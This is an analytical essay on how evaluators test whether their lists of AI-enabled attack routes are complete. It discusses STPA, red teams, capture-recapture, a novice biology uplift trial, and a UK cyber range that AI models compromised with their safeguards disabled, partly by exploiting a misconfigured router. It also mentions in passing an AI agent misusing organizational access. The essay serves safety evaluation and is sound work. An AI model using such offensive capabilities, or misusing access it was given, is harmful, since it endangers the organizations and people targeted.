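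The instructions warned that the main branches probably didn't cover every possibility. Anyone who noticed that the ignition system was absent should have added its share to "all other problems." Most of the missing share went elsewhere, according to the figures in a later account by the same researchers, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*:

| Group | Missing branches | People | Share given to "all other problems" | Share if they had allowed for the gap |
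|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | None | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | None | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students moved only 16% of the missing share to "all other problems" in one version and 28% in the other. They gave the rest to the branches they were shown. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%.

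The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the gaps as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share, compared with 16% for students who saw the same version, though the groups of mechanics were small. The last column comes from other people's estimates rather than repair records, so the experiment shows that people were inconsistent but doesn't show that they were wrong about cars.

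In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought that failures to start, from any cause, were less likely. If the same effect occurs in hazard assessments, readers of a short list would think the listed routes account for nearly all the danger, and would also underestimate the total.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations. People may judge causes by how easily they come to mind, and the label "ignition system" brings up causes that "all other problems" does not. They may sort causes differently from the researchers, for example by placing a loose wire under the battery when the researchers had it in a missing branch. Or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the diagram seemed, and separately studied which causes people thought of and how they sorted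 them. Ease of recall was a broad problem and unclear categories added to it, but trust in the diagram explained none of the error. A warning that a list may be unreliable is therefore unlikely to help much, and evaluators need some way of bringing other routes to mind.

Asking people for more ideas can make them think there are fewer left to find. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) found that people who listed more causes of failure gave less weight to "all other problems" than people who listed fewer. Producing a long list felt difficult, and they apparently took this as a sign that little was left to find. Difficulty had this effect on people who knew relatively little about the subject, while those who knew more relied on the causes they had recalled. So an evaluator who asks nonspecialists for ten missing routes should keep the good ones but disregard any confidence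 in the original list that the nonspecialists gained from the exercise.

### Lists made before anyone sees the developer's

The simplest remedy is for people to list routes themselves before seeing the existing ones. Evaluators give each person a description of the harm, the actor profile and the system. Each person works alone, because the first idea in a meeting can influence all the others. Someone then merges the lists and compares them with the developer's. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case also worked alone at first, but they had already read the company's argument.

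After the comparison, the developer adds any routes that only the outsiders found to its list. The routes that only the developer found are also useful, because they show how much the outsiders' search can miss.

The choice of people probably matters more than their number. Slovic and colleagues collected cases in which experts had overlooked a path to disaster. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realized that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. Someone who understood how the airliner's systems fitted together might have. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators with poor training and a badly designed control room repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems, which someone who worked in control rooms might have foreseen.

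Touzet and colleagues note that published AI risk scenarios tend to stay within one domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Specialists in either field could miss a route that begins with a break-in to a laboratory's computers and ends with a stolen pathogen, so at least one list of routes should come from people who know both fields.

Evaluators can easily list routes independently, but people who trained together and read the same papers are likely to leave out the same ones.

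### Working back from the harm

Evaluators can work forward from something a model can do, such as writing malware, and ask what harm might follow. They can also work backward from the harm and ask what must have happened just before it. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) describes a standard engineering method for each direction.

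Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works forward from a description of the design. An analyst asks how each component could fail and what each failure would do, then rates the failures by severity, frequency and how easy they are to detect. Fault tree analysis works backward from one accident. The analyst asks what could have caused it, then asks the same about each cause until the events are basic enough to need no further analysis.

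In the office projector example, an evaluator who works forward from an AI system that can imitate voices might think of a fake call from the manager telling a cleaner to let a technician in. An evaluator who works backward starts with the theft. The thief took the projector either from the building or from somewhere else, such as the car of an employee who had borrowed it for the weekend. Stealing it from the car involves none of the building's locks, guards or alarms, and an evaluator who began with the building's entrances would probably never think of it.

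Splitting the possibilities into "inside the building" and "somewhere else" covers every case. But "somewhere else" doesn't name any specific possibilities, and the car experiment suggests that people will list too few under it. Evaluators have to keep dividing that category until they reach events that somebody could check.

Forward and backward searches can both miss routes to harm. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) notes that FMEA considers only one cause at a time. A forward search from a single AI capability can similarly miss a harm that requires both the capability and a hired specialist. A backward search can handle combinations, but the analyst still has to think of each cause, and the search won't reveal a harm that nobody chose as a starting point.

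### Looking for failures of control

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that leading AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, expert discussions and forecasting, but describe no systematic method of finding hazards. Mylius suggests that companies use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), either alongside their current methods or to check what those methods have covered. STPA treats accidents as failures of control, which can occur even when every part works as designed, because the parts can be dangerous in combination.

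The input is a description of the whole system, including the people who run it. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, and what information comes back. For every control action in the diagram, they ask whether it would be dangerous in four situations:

- it doesn't happen
- it happens, but in a way or in circumstances that make it unsafe
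- it happens at the wrong time or in the wrong order
- it lasts for the wrong length of time

Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could come about. Evaluators can then compare these scenarios with the listed routes.

A guard locks the office's front door at seven. He might forget, or do it late. He might also lock it on time while the burglar is hiding in a cupboard inside. The burglar can wait for everyone to leave and never has to pick the lock. The second question leads quite directly to this route, even though the guard has done nothing wrong.

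Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared the method with FMEA and fault trees in an experiment with 21 students. Three groups of seven looked for safety requirements in software that controls train doors, antilock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used each method once, on a different system.

| Method | Share of all reported requirements | Share of requirement types | Average time |
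|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA took about a third longer than fault trees and produced nearly twice as many requirements. But the first column adds up to 100%, so it seems to show each method's share of the combined findings. A requirement that every group missed wouldn't lower any method's score. The students also had little experience of safety analysis and were looking for problems in software rather than planning an attack.

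STPA and FMEA each missed hazards that the other found when Sulaman and colleagues compared them on a collision avoidance system for cars. STPA found 22 hazards, 11 of which had no match on the FMEA list, and FMEA found 21, 8 of which had no match on the STPA list. By contrast, STPA's developers, Leveson and Thomas, write in the *STPA Handbook* (2018) that in every evaluation they refer to, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more.

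The results also depend on how analysts carry out each stage. *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, a set of MIT slides, lists projects in aviation, software and other fields that used a newer way of building scenarios. In every project, the new approach revealed scenarios or causes that people had previously overlooked.

Mylius also cites a trial at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part time, using STPA to analyze a service's reliability. They found defects and concluded that an analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging for a small effort, but it is easier to see which defects matter after an incident.

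STPA is probably most useful for harms that arise inside an organization, such as an AI agent misusing access the organization gave it. It is less useful when someone is building a weapon in a private garage, where there are few controls to diagram.

### Red teams that choose their own route

A red team plays the attacker. Evaluators give the team a goal, a set of resources and access to the system or a safe imitation of it. If they also give the team a route, the team can show only whether that route works.

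The National Research Council's review of the 2006 bioterrorism assessment called TOPOFF 3 the most comprehensive terrorism response exercise ever conducted, but the defenders in that exercise were responding to attacks that the organizers had scripted. The council wanted people to play terrorists and try to win, using the information, resources and goals of the group they represented. It considered this a fairly inexpensive way for decision makers to learn what they had overlooked about their opponents.

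Some AI companies' plans are closer to the scripted exercise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave NVIDIA a score of 10% for how it uses red team findings, because its framework covered only risks the company had specified beforehand. The paper recommended open-ended red teaming and, when a team discovers a new route, new risk modeling in every affected area.

A team searching for unlisted routes should not see the developer's list until it has finished. It should also record the plans it abandoned and why, because a plan that was too slow with one model may be practical with the next. Without that record, evaluators won't know that anyone considered the plan.

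Red teaming usually produces a working attack or a credible plan, which is stronger evidence than an idea from a workshop. But as the National Research Council pointed out, it reveals weaknesses without showing how to divide money among defenses. The results can also vary a great deal from team to team. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they can depend on the team's members and instructions, the number of attack rounds, and the tools the model can use. The National Research Council suggested repeating exercises independently to see how much the results change.

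When the team finds nothing, the result is hard to interpret without knowing how likely the team was to find a route that existed. Suppose evaluators think there is a 50% chance that a serious unlisted route exists. Finding nothing lowers that chance to 17% if the team would find such a route 80% of the time, but only to 44% if it would find one 20% of the time.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a test's value depends on how well it distinguishes a safe system from an unsafe one, rather than on how often attacks succeed. This makes rare harms particularly hard to test for. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 attempts, testers need about 30,000 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Kaur audited eight sets of tests and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic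 ones.

Evaluators can roughly estimate a team's ability to find missing routes by withholding one they already know about and seeing whether the team finds it. If three out of four teams find the route, a similar team's report that nothing is missing is stronger evidence than if none of them had. The test is still likely to overstate the teams' ability, since a route the evaluators know is probably easier to find than one they don't.

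### Checking the list against past incidents

Real attackers also choose their own routes, so evaluators can check whether past incidents fit their list. They should use incidents that were not used to build it. For example, Google DeepMind drew on incident records to build its cyber framework, so a good match with those records would be little evidence that the framework is complete. One solution is to build the list from incidents before a certain date and test it on later ones.

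For each incident, evaluators record whether the attacker followed a listed route throughout, followed one but skipped or added a step, or did something else. They need to describe the routes precisely before they begin. A route as vague as "get in, take something and leave" fits almost any burglary, so a list containing it would almost always appear complete.

Even if all of 20 later incidents fit the list, up to about 14% of incidents could still fall outside it, using the usual 95% confidence limit. That calculation assumes the 20 are representative of future incidents, which they may not be. Records include only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, so they may omit routes that involve successful concealment.

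New AI abilities create a more basic problem, since they can make a once laborious route easy. For example, an AI system might imitate a manager's voice and phone all 400 of a company's employees in an afternoon, looking for one who would agree to leave a door unlocked. Incident records contain nothing about such a route until someone has used it, so they are least informative about the routes that a new model is most likely to open.

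People tend to rely on old records despite their limits. Slovic and colleagues quote a 1962 study by Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience" and treated recent floods as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about. Protection can also make old records misleading. Dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged so much building on flood plains that average yearly losses rose.

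### Estimating how many routes are missing

Even after several searches, evaluators need some idea of how many routes they still haven't found. Biologists have a similar problem when estimating how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch another batch. If half of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish.

Capture-recapture estimation can apply the same reasoning to lists of routes. Suppose one team lists 20 routes, another lists 15, and 10 routes appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's routes. If it has also found half of all the routes that exist, the total is:

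20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams know 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 routes, so about five are missing. The result is very sensitive to the overlap:

| Routes on both lists | Estimated total | Known routes | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 8 | 37.5 | 27 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| 12 | 25 | 23 | 2 |
| 14 | 21.4 | 21 | 0.4 |

The overlap could easily have been 8 by chance instead of 10, which would double the estimated number of missing routes, or 12, which would cut it by more than half.

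The bottom row shows what can happen when the teams have the same training. Each team lists as many routes as before, but 14 of them now appear on both lists. The estimated total falls to about 21, so almost nothing seems to be missing. But the teams have found four fewer distinct routes than when they shared only 10, and the number of real routes hasn't changed.

Even teams that work independently can underestimate the total if some routes are much easier to find than others. Suppose there are 20 obvious routes and 10 obscure ones, and each of two teams independently finds 90% of the obvious routes and 10% of the obscure ones. On average, each team lists 19 routes, and about 16 appear on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 22, which implies that the teams have found nearly every route, but about eight are still missing. The problem is worse when the teams are similar, because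 the same routes are obscure to both.

The overlap can also be too small. A team of hackers and a team of locksmiths might share only five routes because they looked in different places, and the formula would then greatly overestimate the number of missing routes.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the early 1990s to estimate how many faults remain after several people have inspected the same document. In 2000, Lionel Briand and three colleagues compared such estimates with the actual number of faults. When there were too few inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. Briand and his colleagues recommended a version that allows for some faults being harder to find than others. Evaluators could also use this version if they have more than two teams, but they will rarely be able to check the estimate because nobody can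 count all the routes to a catastrophe afterward.

The teams must also agree on what counts as one route. If one team writes "climb through a window" and the other lists six windows separately, the overlap could be one or six. In the lists from Sulaman and colleagues, 13 FMEA hazards match only 11 STPA hazards, because two of the STPA hazards each cover two FMEA hazards. With the original totals of 22 and 21, an overlap of 13 gives an estimate of about 36 hazards, while an overlap of 11 gives 42. If both lists use the same units, the estimate is 38 or 39, depending on which method's units they use. For attack routes, evaluators could decide in advance how finely to divide the steps, then count two descriptions as one route if they contain the same steps.

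Even an accurate total would not measure how dangerous the routes are. Five missing routes might all be unworkable, or one of them might be easy to use.

### Why no search can prove the list complete

Developers may need a systematic method to be highly confident that they have found every significant risk, as Mylius argues, but such a method isn't enough. Finding a new route proves that the old list was incomplete, but finding none doesn't prove that the list is complete, because the search may have been poor. Capture-recapture, which estimates the number of missing routes from the overlap between two teams' lists, has the same problem, because a route that neither team could have thought of doesn't affect the lists or their overlap.

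People keep finding routes to add even in small systems that have been studied for decades. Engineers have repeatedly redrawn a textbook fault tree for a pressure vessel. *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a 2014 mailing-list post, says that some simple analysis produced a tree "more complete" than the textbook's and two later versions. Unlike a pressure vessel, an AI system may gain new tools before its evaluators finish studying it.

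Evaluators can at least publish an account of how they searched along with their list of routes. It should state who took part, what they had seen beforehand, how long they spent and how many new routes the latest attempt added. The list is clearly unfinished if the last team added six serious routes. If that team added none, readers need to know whether it had any reason to think differently from the one before.

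## Checking step scores against whole-task results

Evaluators can also check a list of steps by using it to predict how often people or AI systems will complete the whole task. They measure how often the participants succeed at each step, calculate the expected success rate for the whole task, then have them attempt it and compare the actual rate with the prediction. A failed prediction can reveal that the list is wrong before anyone knows what is missing, whereas searching for a missing route only works if somebody thinks of it.

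### Predicting the whole from the steps

Suppose a company builds a copy of its office and asks volunteers to steal the projector with coaching from an AI system. In separate tests, 90% of them find a time when the building is empty, 20% pick the front lock and 80% find the meeting room. If the steps are independent, 14.4% of volunteers (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8) should succeed in stealing the projector.

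The steps may well not be independent, because a volunteer who is good at one is often good at the others. But one limit holds however the steps affect each other. Anyone who completes every step has completed the hardest one, so success on all the steps can't be more frequent than success on the weakest:

P(every step succeeds) ≤ the smallest of p₁, p₂, …, pₖ

Here the limit is 20%. If 35% of the volunteers come out with the projector, either at least 15% of all volunteers got in without picking the lock, or the lock test's figure was too low. Evaluators can usually tell which by watching recordings of the successful attempts.

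The success rate on the lock test could be too low for several reasons. If the test allows one attempt and the burglary allows three, a volunteer with a 20% chance per attempt has a 49% chance of picking the lock during the burglary. Volunteers may also do better during the burglary because they have just spent an hour watching the staff use the door. Small samples can also produce a gap by chance. If 4 of 20 volunteers pick the lock and 7 of 20 take the projector, the underlying rates could easily be the same, but 40 of 200 and 70 of 200 almost certainly reflect different rates.

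Adding up the failure rates also gives a lower limit on the whole-task success rate. Suppose the success rates for the three steps are 90%, 90% and 80%. At most 10% + 10% + 20% = 40% of volunteers can fail at least one step, so at least 60% should complete all three. If the steps are independent, about 65% should.

| Share who complete the whole task | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Above 80% | Some volunteers skip the weakest step, or the test of that step was too hard |
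| 65% to 80% | The same volunteers tend to succeed at every step |
| 60% to 65% | Volunteers who do well at one step tend to do slightly worse at another |
| Below 60% | The list lacks a step, a handover fails, or a step test was too easy |

A handover fails when the result of one step is no use for the next. A volunteer might pass the first test by choosing four in the morning, pass the lock test in a bright workshop, and then fail at the door because he can't see the lock. The list includes every step, but nobody tested the lock at the hour he chose.

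The lower limit drops quickly as routes get longer. With five steps at 80% each, the failure rates add up to 100%, so the limit is zero and dependence between the steps could in principle explain any low result. In practice, people who are good at one step are seldom bad at the next, so a result far below the prediction that assumes independent steps is still a good reason to look for a missing step.

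A correct prediction is weaker evidence than it looks, because a missing route and a missing step can cancel out. Go back to the first set of figures, which predicted 14.4%. Suppose the office also has an unlisted window, which opens straight into the meeting room and which 30% of volunteers can climb through, and an unlisted alarm that protects both entrances and that 39% can disable. If volunteers try both routes, the share who complete the theft is:

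0.9 × [1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.8)(1 − 0.3)] × 0.39 ≈ 0.145

The prediction would be almost exactly right even though the list has two serious gaps.

### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran a trial that allows this kind of comparison. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was harmless. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other half also had the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

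Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence: keeping human cells alive (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing the virus. To decide how many people to recruit, the researchers estimated success at each core task from pilot simulations and combined the estimates, allowing for some correlation between two of the tasks. The observed task rates in this table come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

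| | Internet only, assumed | Internet only, observed | With AI, assumed | With AI, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The prediction for the whole sequence was far too high, mainly because the estimates for cloning and virus production were too high. Outside experts and experienced forecasters also overestimated the completion rates, predicting that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the sequence.

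Hong and colleagues also say that cell culture was much easier than expected, which challenges the belief that beginners need a mentor to learn it. Their own planning figure for the internet group was almost right, so they must have been comparing the result with some other expectation. The result is still a reason to be cautious about bottlenecks that experts choose by judgment. An evaluator who had picked cell culture as the barrier would have tested a step that more than half of the beginners could manage without AI.

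Multiplying the observed task rates, which assumes the tasks are independent, also underpredicts how many people completed the whole sequence. It gives 2.0% for the AI group and 1.2% for the internet group, or about one or two people in each, but four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three tasks. The gap arose partly because some participants were evidently better at everything, and partly because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. In both groups, the completion rate for all three tasks was well below the lowest success rate on any single task, so these results don't suggest that anyone bypassed a core task.

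The trial had so few successes that it provides little evidence about whether AI helped people finish. It had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of completing the sequence, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them. Hong and colleagues got a more precise estimate by pooling all five tasks. It suggests that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is fairly good evidence against a very large effect from those models on those tasks, but it is compatible with no effect.

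### Ahead at 21 of 22 steps

Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 steps and behind only at the last step of cloning. Active Site gives the count as 16 of 17 in its summary, probably because it left out the five steps of a task outside the core sequence.

The AI group led at nearly every step but finished one person behind the internet group. In the AI group, 12 people completed cloning and 14 produced the virus, but only four did everything. In the internet group, 14 completed cloning, nine produced the virus, and five did everything. Fewer people in the internet group produced the virus, but more of those who did had also completed cloning. With numbers this small, that could easily be luck.

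The 21 leads are also weaker evidence than 21 independent wins. The steps come in sequence, so anyone who reaches a late step is counted at all the earlier ones. The first step of each task was just reporting that one had started it, and more people in the AI group did so. That early lead can persist in several later comparisons. A statistical model that accounts for this sequence gives a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

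Step scores also depend on how researchers define the steps. Before the trial, the researchers set an intermediate milestone for virus production, based on the share of cells that took up the genetic material. At that milestone the AI group was slightly behind, at 13.0% against 13.2%. The later count used a much easier threshold for the same stage, and the AI group was ahead.

The milestone also fails the weakest-step test. Ten people in the AI group reached it, but 14 passed the final test of how much virus they had produced, so at least four succeeded without reaching what the researchers had treated as a stage on the way. One likely reason is that the researchers lowered the final threshold to a fifth of its original level. They did this after the trial but before they knew who had been in which group, because they had supplied only small amounts of material. An evaluator who used the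 milestone as an indicator would have concluded that at most 13% of the group could succeed, when 18% did.

### What the trial left out

The trial's "whole task" was three separate tasks. Participants received ready-made genetic material for virus production instead of using what they had assembled themselves. This was good for safety and let people attempt more of the tasks, but it meant that mistakes in cloning or in the handover couldn't spoil virus production. Hong and colleagues also simplified the cloning.

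Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, so they didn't have to acquire materials or set up a lab. They did have to work out what they needed from a stock list that included irrelevant items. The trial also blocked email and messaging and barred participants from studying the tasks between sessions.

These choices affected the result in different directions. Having to set up a laboratory and join the tasks together would probably have lowered success in both groups, while a knowledgeable friend would have raised it. The effect of these choices on the difference between the groups is harder to tell, because an AI system might be more or less useful for some of the omitted parts than for the parts in the trial.

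In an essay for METR, one of the trial's authors points out that it directly addressed only one threat model, in which a novice uses AI to do laboratory work that would otherwise be out of reach. According to the essay, studies of AI help for expert teams are likely to be substantially harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at novel research is difficult to define. The essay also says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects. They could underestimate them because people may be slow to learn how to use the models. In this trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it.

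The trial cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year of dedicated work. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The essay therefore proposes about two trials a year, rather than one for every model.

### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

The cloning results initially seemed to show that manual skills were the main obstacle. In the AI group, 60 people asked for materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having asked for the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, which suggested that the other 44 with the right materials had failed at the laboratory bench.

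Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reached a different conclusion after reviewing the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for SecureBio and RAND, a US research institute. The participants' first task, which they could do entirely at a computer, was to choose which of 17 supplied pieces of DNA to combine and by what method. Many participants counted as correct had asked for several pieces that included the right ones, but then used the wrong ones.

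The reanalysis therefore looked at what each person used in their last attempt. Of the 60 people, 27 used a wrong combination, and another four used a right combination with the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded.

| Stage | Original coding | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for materials | 60 of 77 (78%) | 60 of 77 (78%) |
| Made a workable choice | 56 of 60 (93%) | 29 of 60 (48%) |
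| Completed the task | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |

The original coding and the reanalysis give the same overall success rate, 12 of 77, but they differ on where people failed, which strongly affects predictions of what a better model would do. If a new model gave all 60 people the right choice and everything else stayed the same, about 13 people would complete the task under the original coding, while as many as 25 could under the reanalysis. An evaluator using the original coding would therefore have concluded that better advice would barely raise the success rate.

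The original coding listed the right step, but the indicator for it was flawed because people could pass the test by asking for more than they needed. The failure then showed up at the next stage, where it looked like a lack of laboratory skill.

The 41% figure probably overestimates how often this whole group could have done the laboratory work. The 29 people who made a workable choice may have been more careful or more capable than the other 31, some of whom might have failed in the laboratory even with the right pieces. If those 31 had succeeded only 10% of the time, perfect advice would have produced about 15 successes rather than 25. On the other hand, the figure may understate the laboratory skill of the 29, because some of them may have settled on the right combination late in the trial and run out of time.

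It is unclear how much of this was due to the AI models. The conversations show that the models often gave wrong advice, and Hong and colleagues had already noted that the models frequently suggested incorrect sequences and materials. People in the AI group made their first request for materials sooner than people in the internet group, but that request was no more likely to be correct. The counts in the table cover only the AI group, so they don't show whether internet users made better choices in the end.

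Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes the 2025 models made. The 2025 models were also much worse at handling poorly written questions, the kind beginners tend to ask. A new trial might well find greater uplift. But the accuracy of advice is itself a step score, and people would still have to do the laboratory work.

A study published in early 2026 by Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, found a much larger effect on computer-based work. Novices who answered difficult biology questions with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores.

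The reanalysis weakens one explanation for the two results, that AI helps with thinking and not with handling equipment, because choosing the DNA pieces was computer work and nearly half of those who attempted it got the combination wrong. The two studies also differ in how the problem is presented to novices. Test questions are usually written by an expert who includes the necessary details, whereas a beginner in the laboratory has to notice that there is a question, find the relevant data and judge whether the answer makes sense. Scale AI found some sign of the same difficulty, since the models often did better alone than when novices used them.

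A high score on prepared questions can be accurate and still overpredict success on a whole task if part of the task is working out what to ask. Evaluators could add this to their list of steps and test it by giving novices a goal and the raw materials, but no question.

### A network with no planted way in

Participants in Active Site's trial had to find their own methods, but Active Site chose the tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, has gone further and left the choice of tasks open too. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the result of its hardest cyber range so far. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which people or AI systems can practice attacks.

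In its earlier ranges, AISI arranged weaknesses into a chain for the model to follow. The Last Ones, for example, has 32 steps. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole chain in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, which implies that the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. Step counts measure how far a model gets along a route its evaluators already know.

Zero Energy has no such chain. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. A model starts on a machine with network access but no login details, and has to gain administrative control of the research section without being told how.

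GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

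Testing separate steps would have been of limited use here, because the designers knew of no route to divide into steps. They could still have tested general skills such as finding software flaws. But AISI reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. A test that gives a model one program with one flaw can't measure whether the model would combine clues from several systems.

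A perfect record also makes the weakest-step limit a strict test. If a model succeeds in all 12 runs, its true success rate is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. If evaluators had called a step necessary, but a fair test showed that the model managed it only half the time, they would know from the 12 runs that the model could get around that step.

Scores from other tests can't substitute for scores on the steps of the task itself. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), reports that the model solved 20 of 22 self-contained tasks at least once, but succeeded only 59% of the time on average in scenarios that required a full attack. These figures count success differently, since a model that solves a task once in many attempts gets full credit in the first and very little in the second. The scenarios may also contain harder steps than the self-contained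 tasks. The gap therefore doesn't show how much difficulty the model has in joining steps together. To measure that, evaluators would need success rates for the same steps that make up the scenarios.

An open range has no set route, which is a disadvantage when a model fails. Evaluators can't report that GPT-5.6 Sol got two-thirds of the way, so they have to read its records and judge how close it came. A successful run is more useful, because evaluators can add the model's route to their list. They should also check whether all 23 successful runs took the same route. If they did, closing that route might stop these models for a while. If the runs took several routes, the designers had overlooked more than one thing.

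### The mistake in the range

A misconfigured router also gave the models an advantage that AISI had not intended. They could send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network. Help Net Security reports that this let them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the external machines. AISI describes the models as starting from "assumed compromise," although they still had no login details.

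This weakens the result as evidence about an outside attacker, who would have had to complete an additional step on a correctly configured network. The 23 successes don't show how often the models would have managed that step. They are better evidence of what these models can do after being given a foothold.

The mistake is also evidence that designers' lists of necessary steps can be wrong. AISI meant the outer machines to be a barrier, so its design in effect treated breaking into one of them as a necessary step. The designers controlled every part of the network, had months to build it and got help from specialists, yet a single wrong setting made the step optional. Even a perfectly accurate separate test of whether models could break into the outer machines might have led to the wrong conclusion about this network.

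Ordinary companies make such mistakes too, usually in larger, older networks that fewer experts have examined, so it would be wrong to dismiss everything that depended on the router as an accident of the experiment. But one mistake doesn't show how common such mistakes are, and the list of barriers for a well-maintained network may be more reliable than this case suggests.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI plans to correct the range and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. This would let evaluators estimate how often a model completes the missing step, the break-in, without testing it separately. Suppose a model succeeds in 95% of runs from inside and 40% from outside. If every successful outside run passes through the same inside position, the model must reach that position about 42% of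 the time, since 0.42 × 0.95 ≈ 0.40. Evaluators could then test the break-in by itself. If the model succeeds only 10% of the time in that test, it is probably getting in some other way during the full runs.

### The setting and the actor

An end-to-end test can reveal an unlisted route only if the test setting contains one. In a test of a building's security, for example, the designer decides what is in the building, who the burglar is and how long he has, so the test can't reveal a route that depends on anything else.

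Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff watching for intruders. AISI switched off one set of Windows protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and it tested the models with their own safeguards disabled. The lack of staff and the disabled protections and safeguards made the attack easier than it might be elsewhere. But the models had no internet access or human help. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

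The range also had no real users and none of the cloud services that most organizations rely on. Without users, it couldn't test any attack that begins by deceiving an employee. According to Binance, the thieves who robbed it in October 2026 used a sham job interview and software they had tampered with. Zero Energy had no employees to target this way. If both Astra models had failed, that wouldn't have shown that they couldn't help someone break into a company like the one AISI simulated, because the test covered only attacks on the machines.

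The Active Site trial specified the actor more narrowly than the route. Its success rates apply to beginners who worked alone. Someone with some training, more than 156 hours, or a friend to call might have found different steps difficult.

Comparing step scores with whole-task results can also miss some routes. If evaluators measure both the steps and the whole task with the same kind of person in the same kind of building, a route that needs a different kind of person or building affects neither result. The step scores could then predict the whole-task result correctly every time without revealing anything about that route.

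Evaluators can widen a test by changing one of its fixed conditions and running it again. In a cyber range, for instance, they could add simulated employees who read email and answer the phone. This would open some of the routes that Zero Energy excluded, but the results would depend on how easily the simulated employees were fooled compared with real ones.

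## What indicators can still show when the list is incomplete

Searching for missing routes and comparing step scores with whole-task results can improve a list, but neither can prove it complete. Developers still have to decide whether to release each new model, usually relying on scores from a list with gaps. Those gaps weaken some conclusions more than others.

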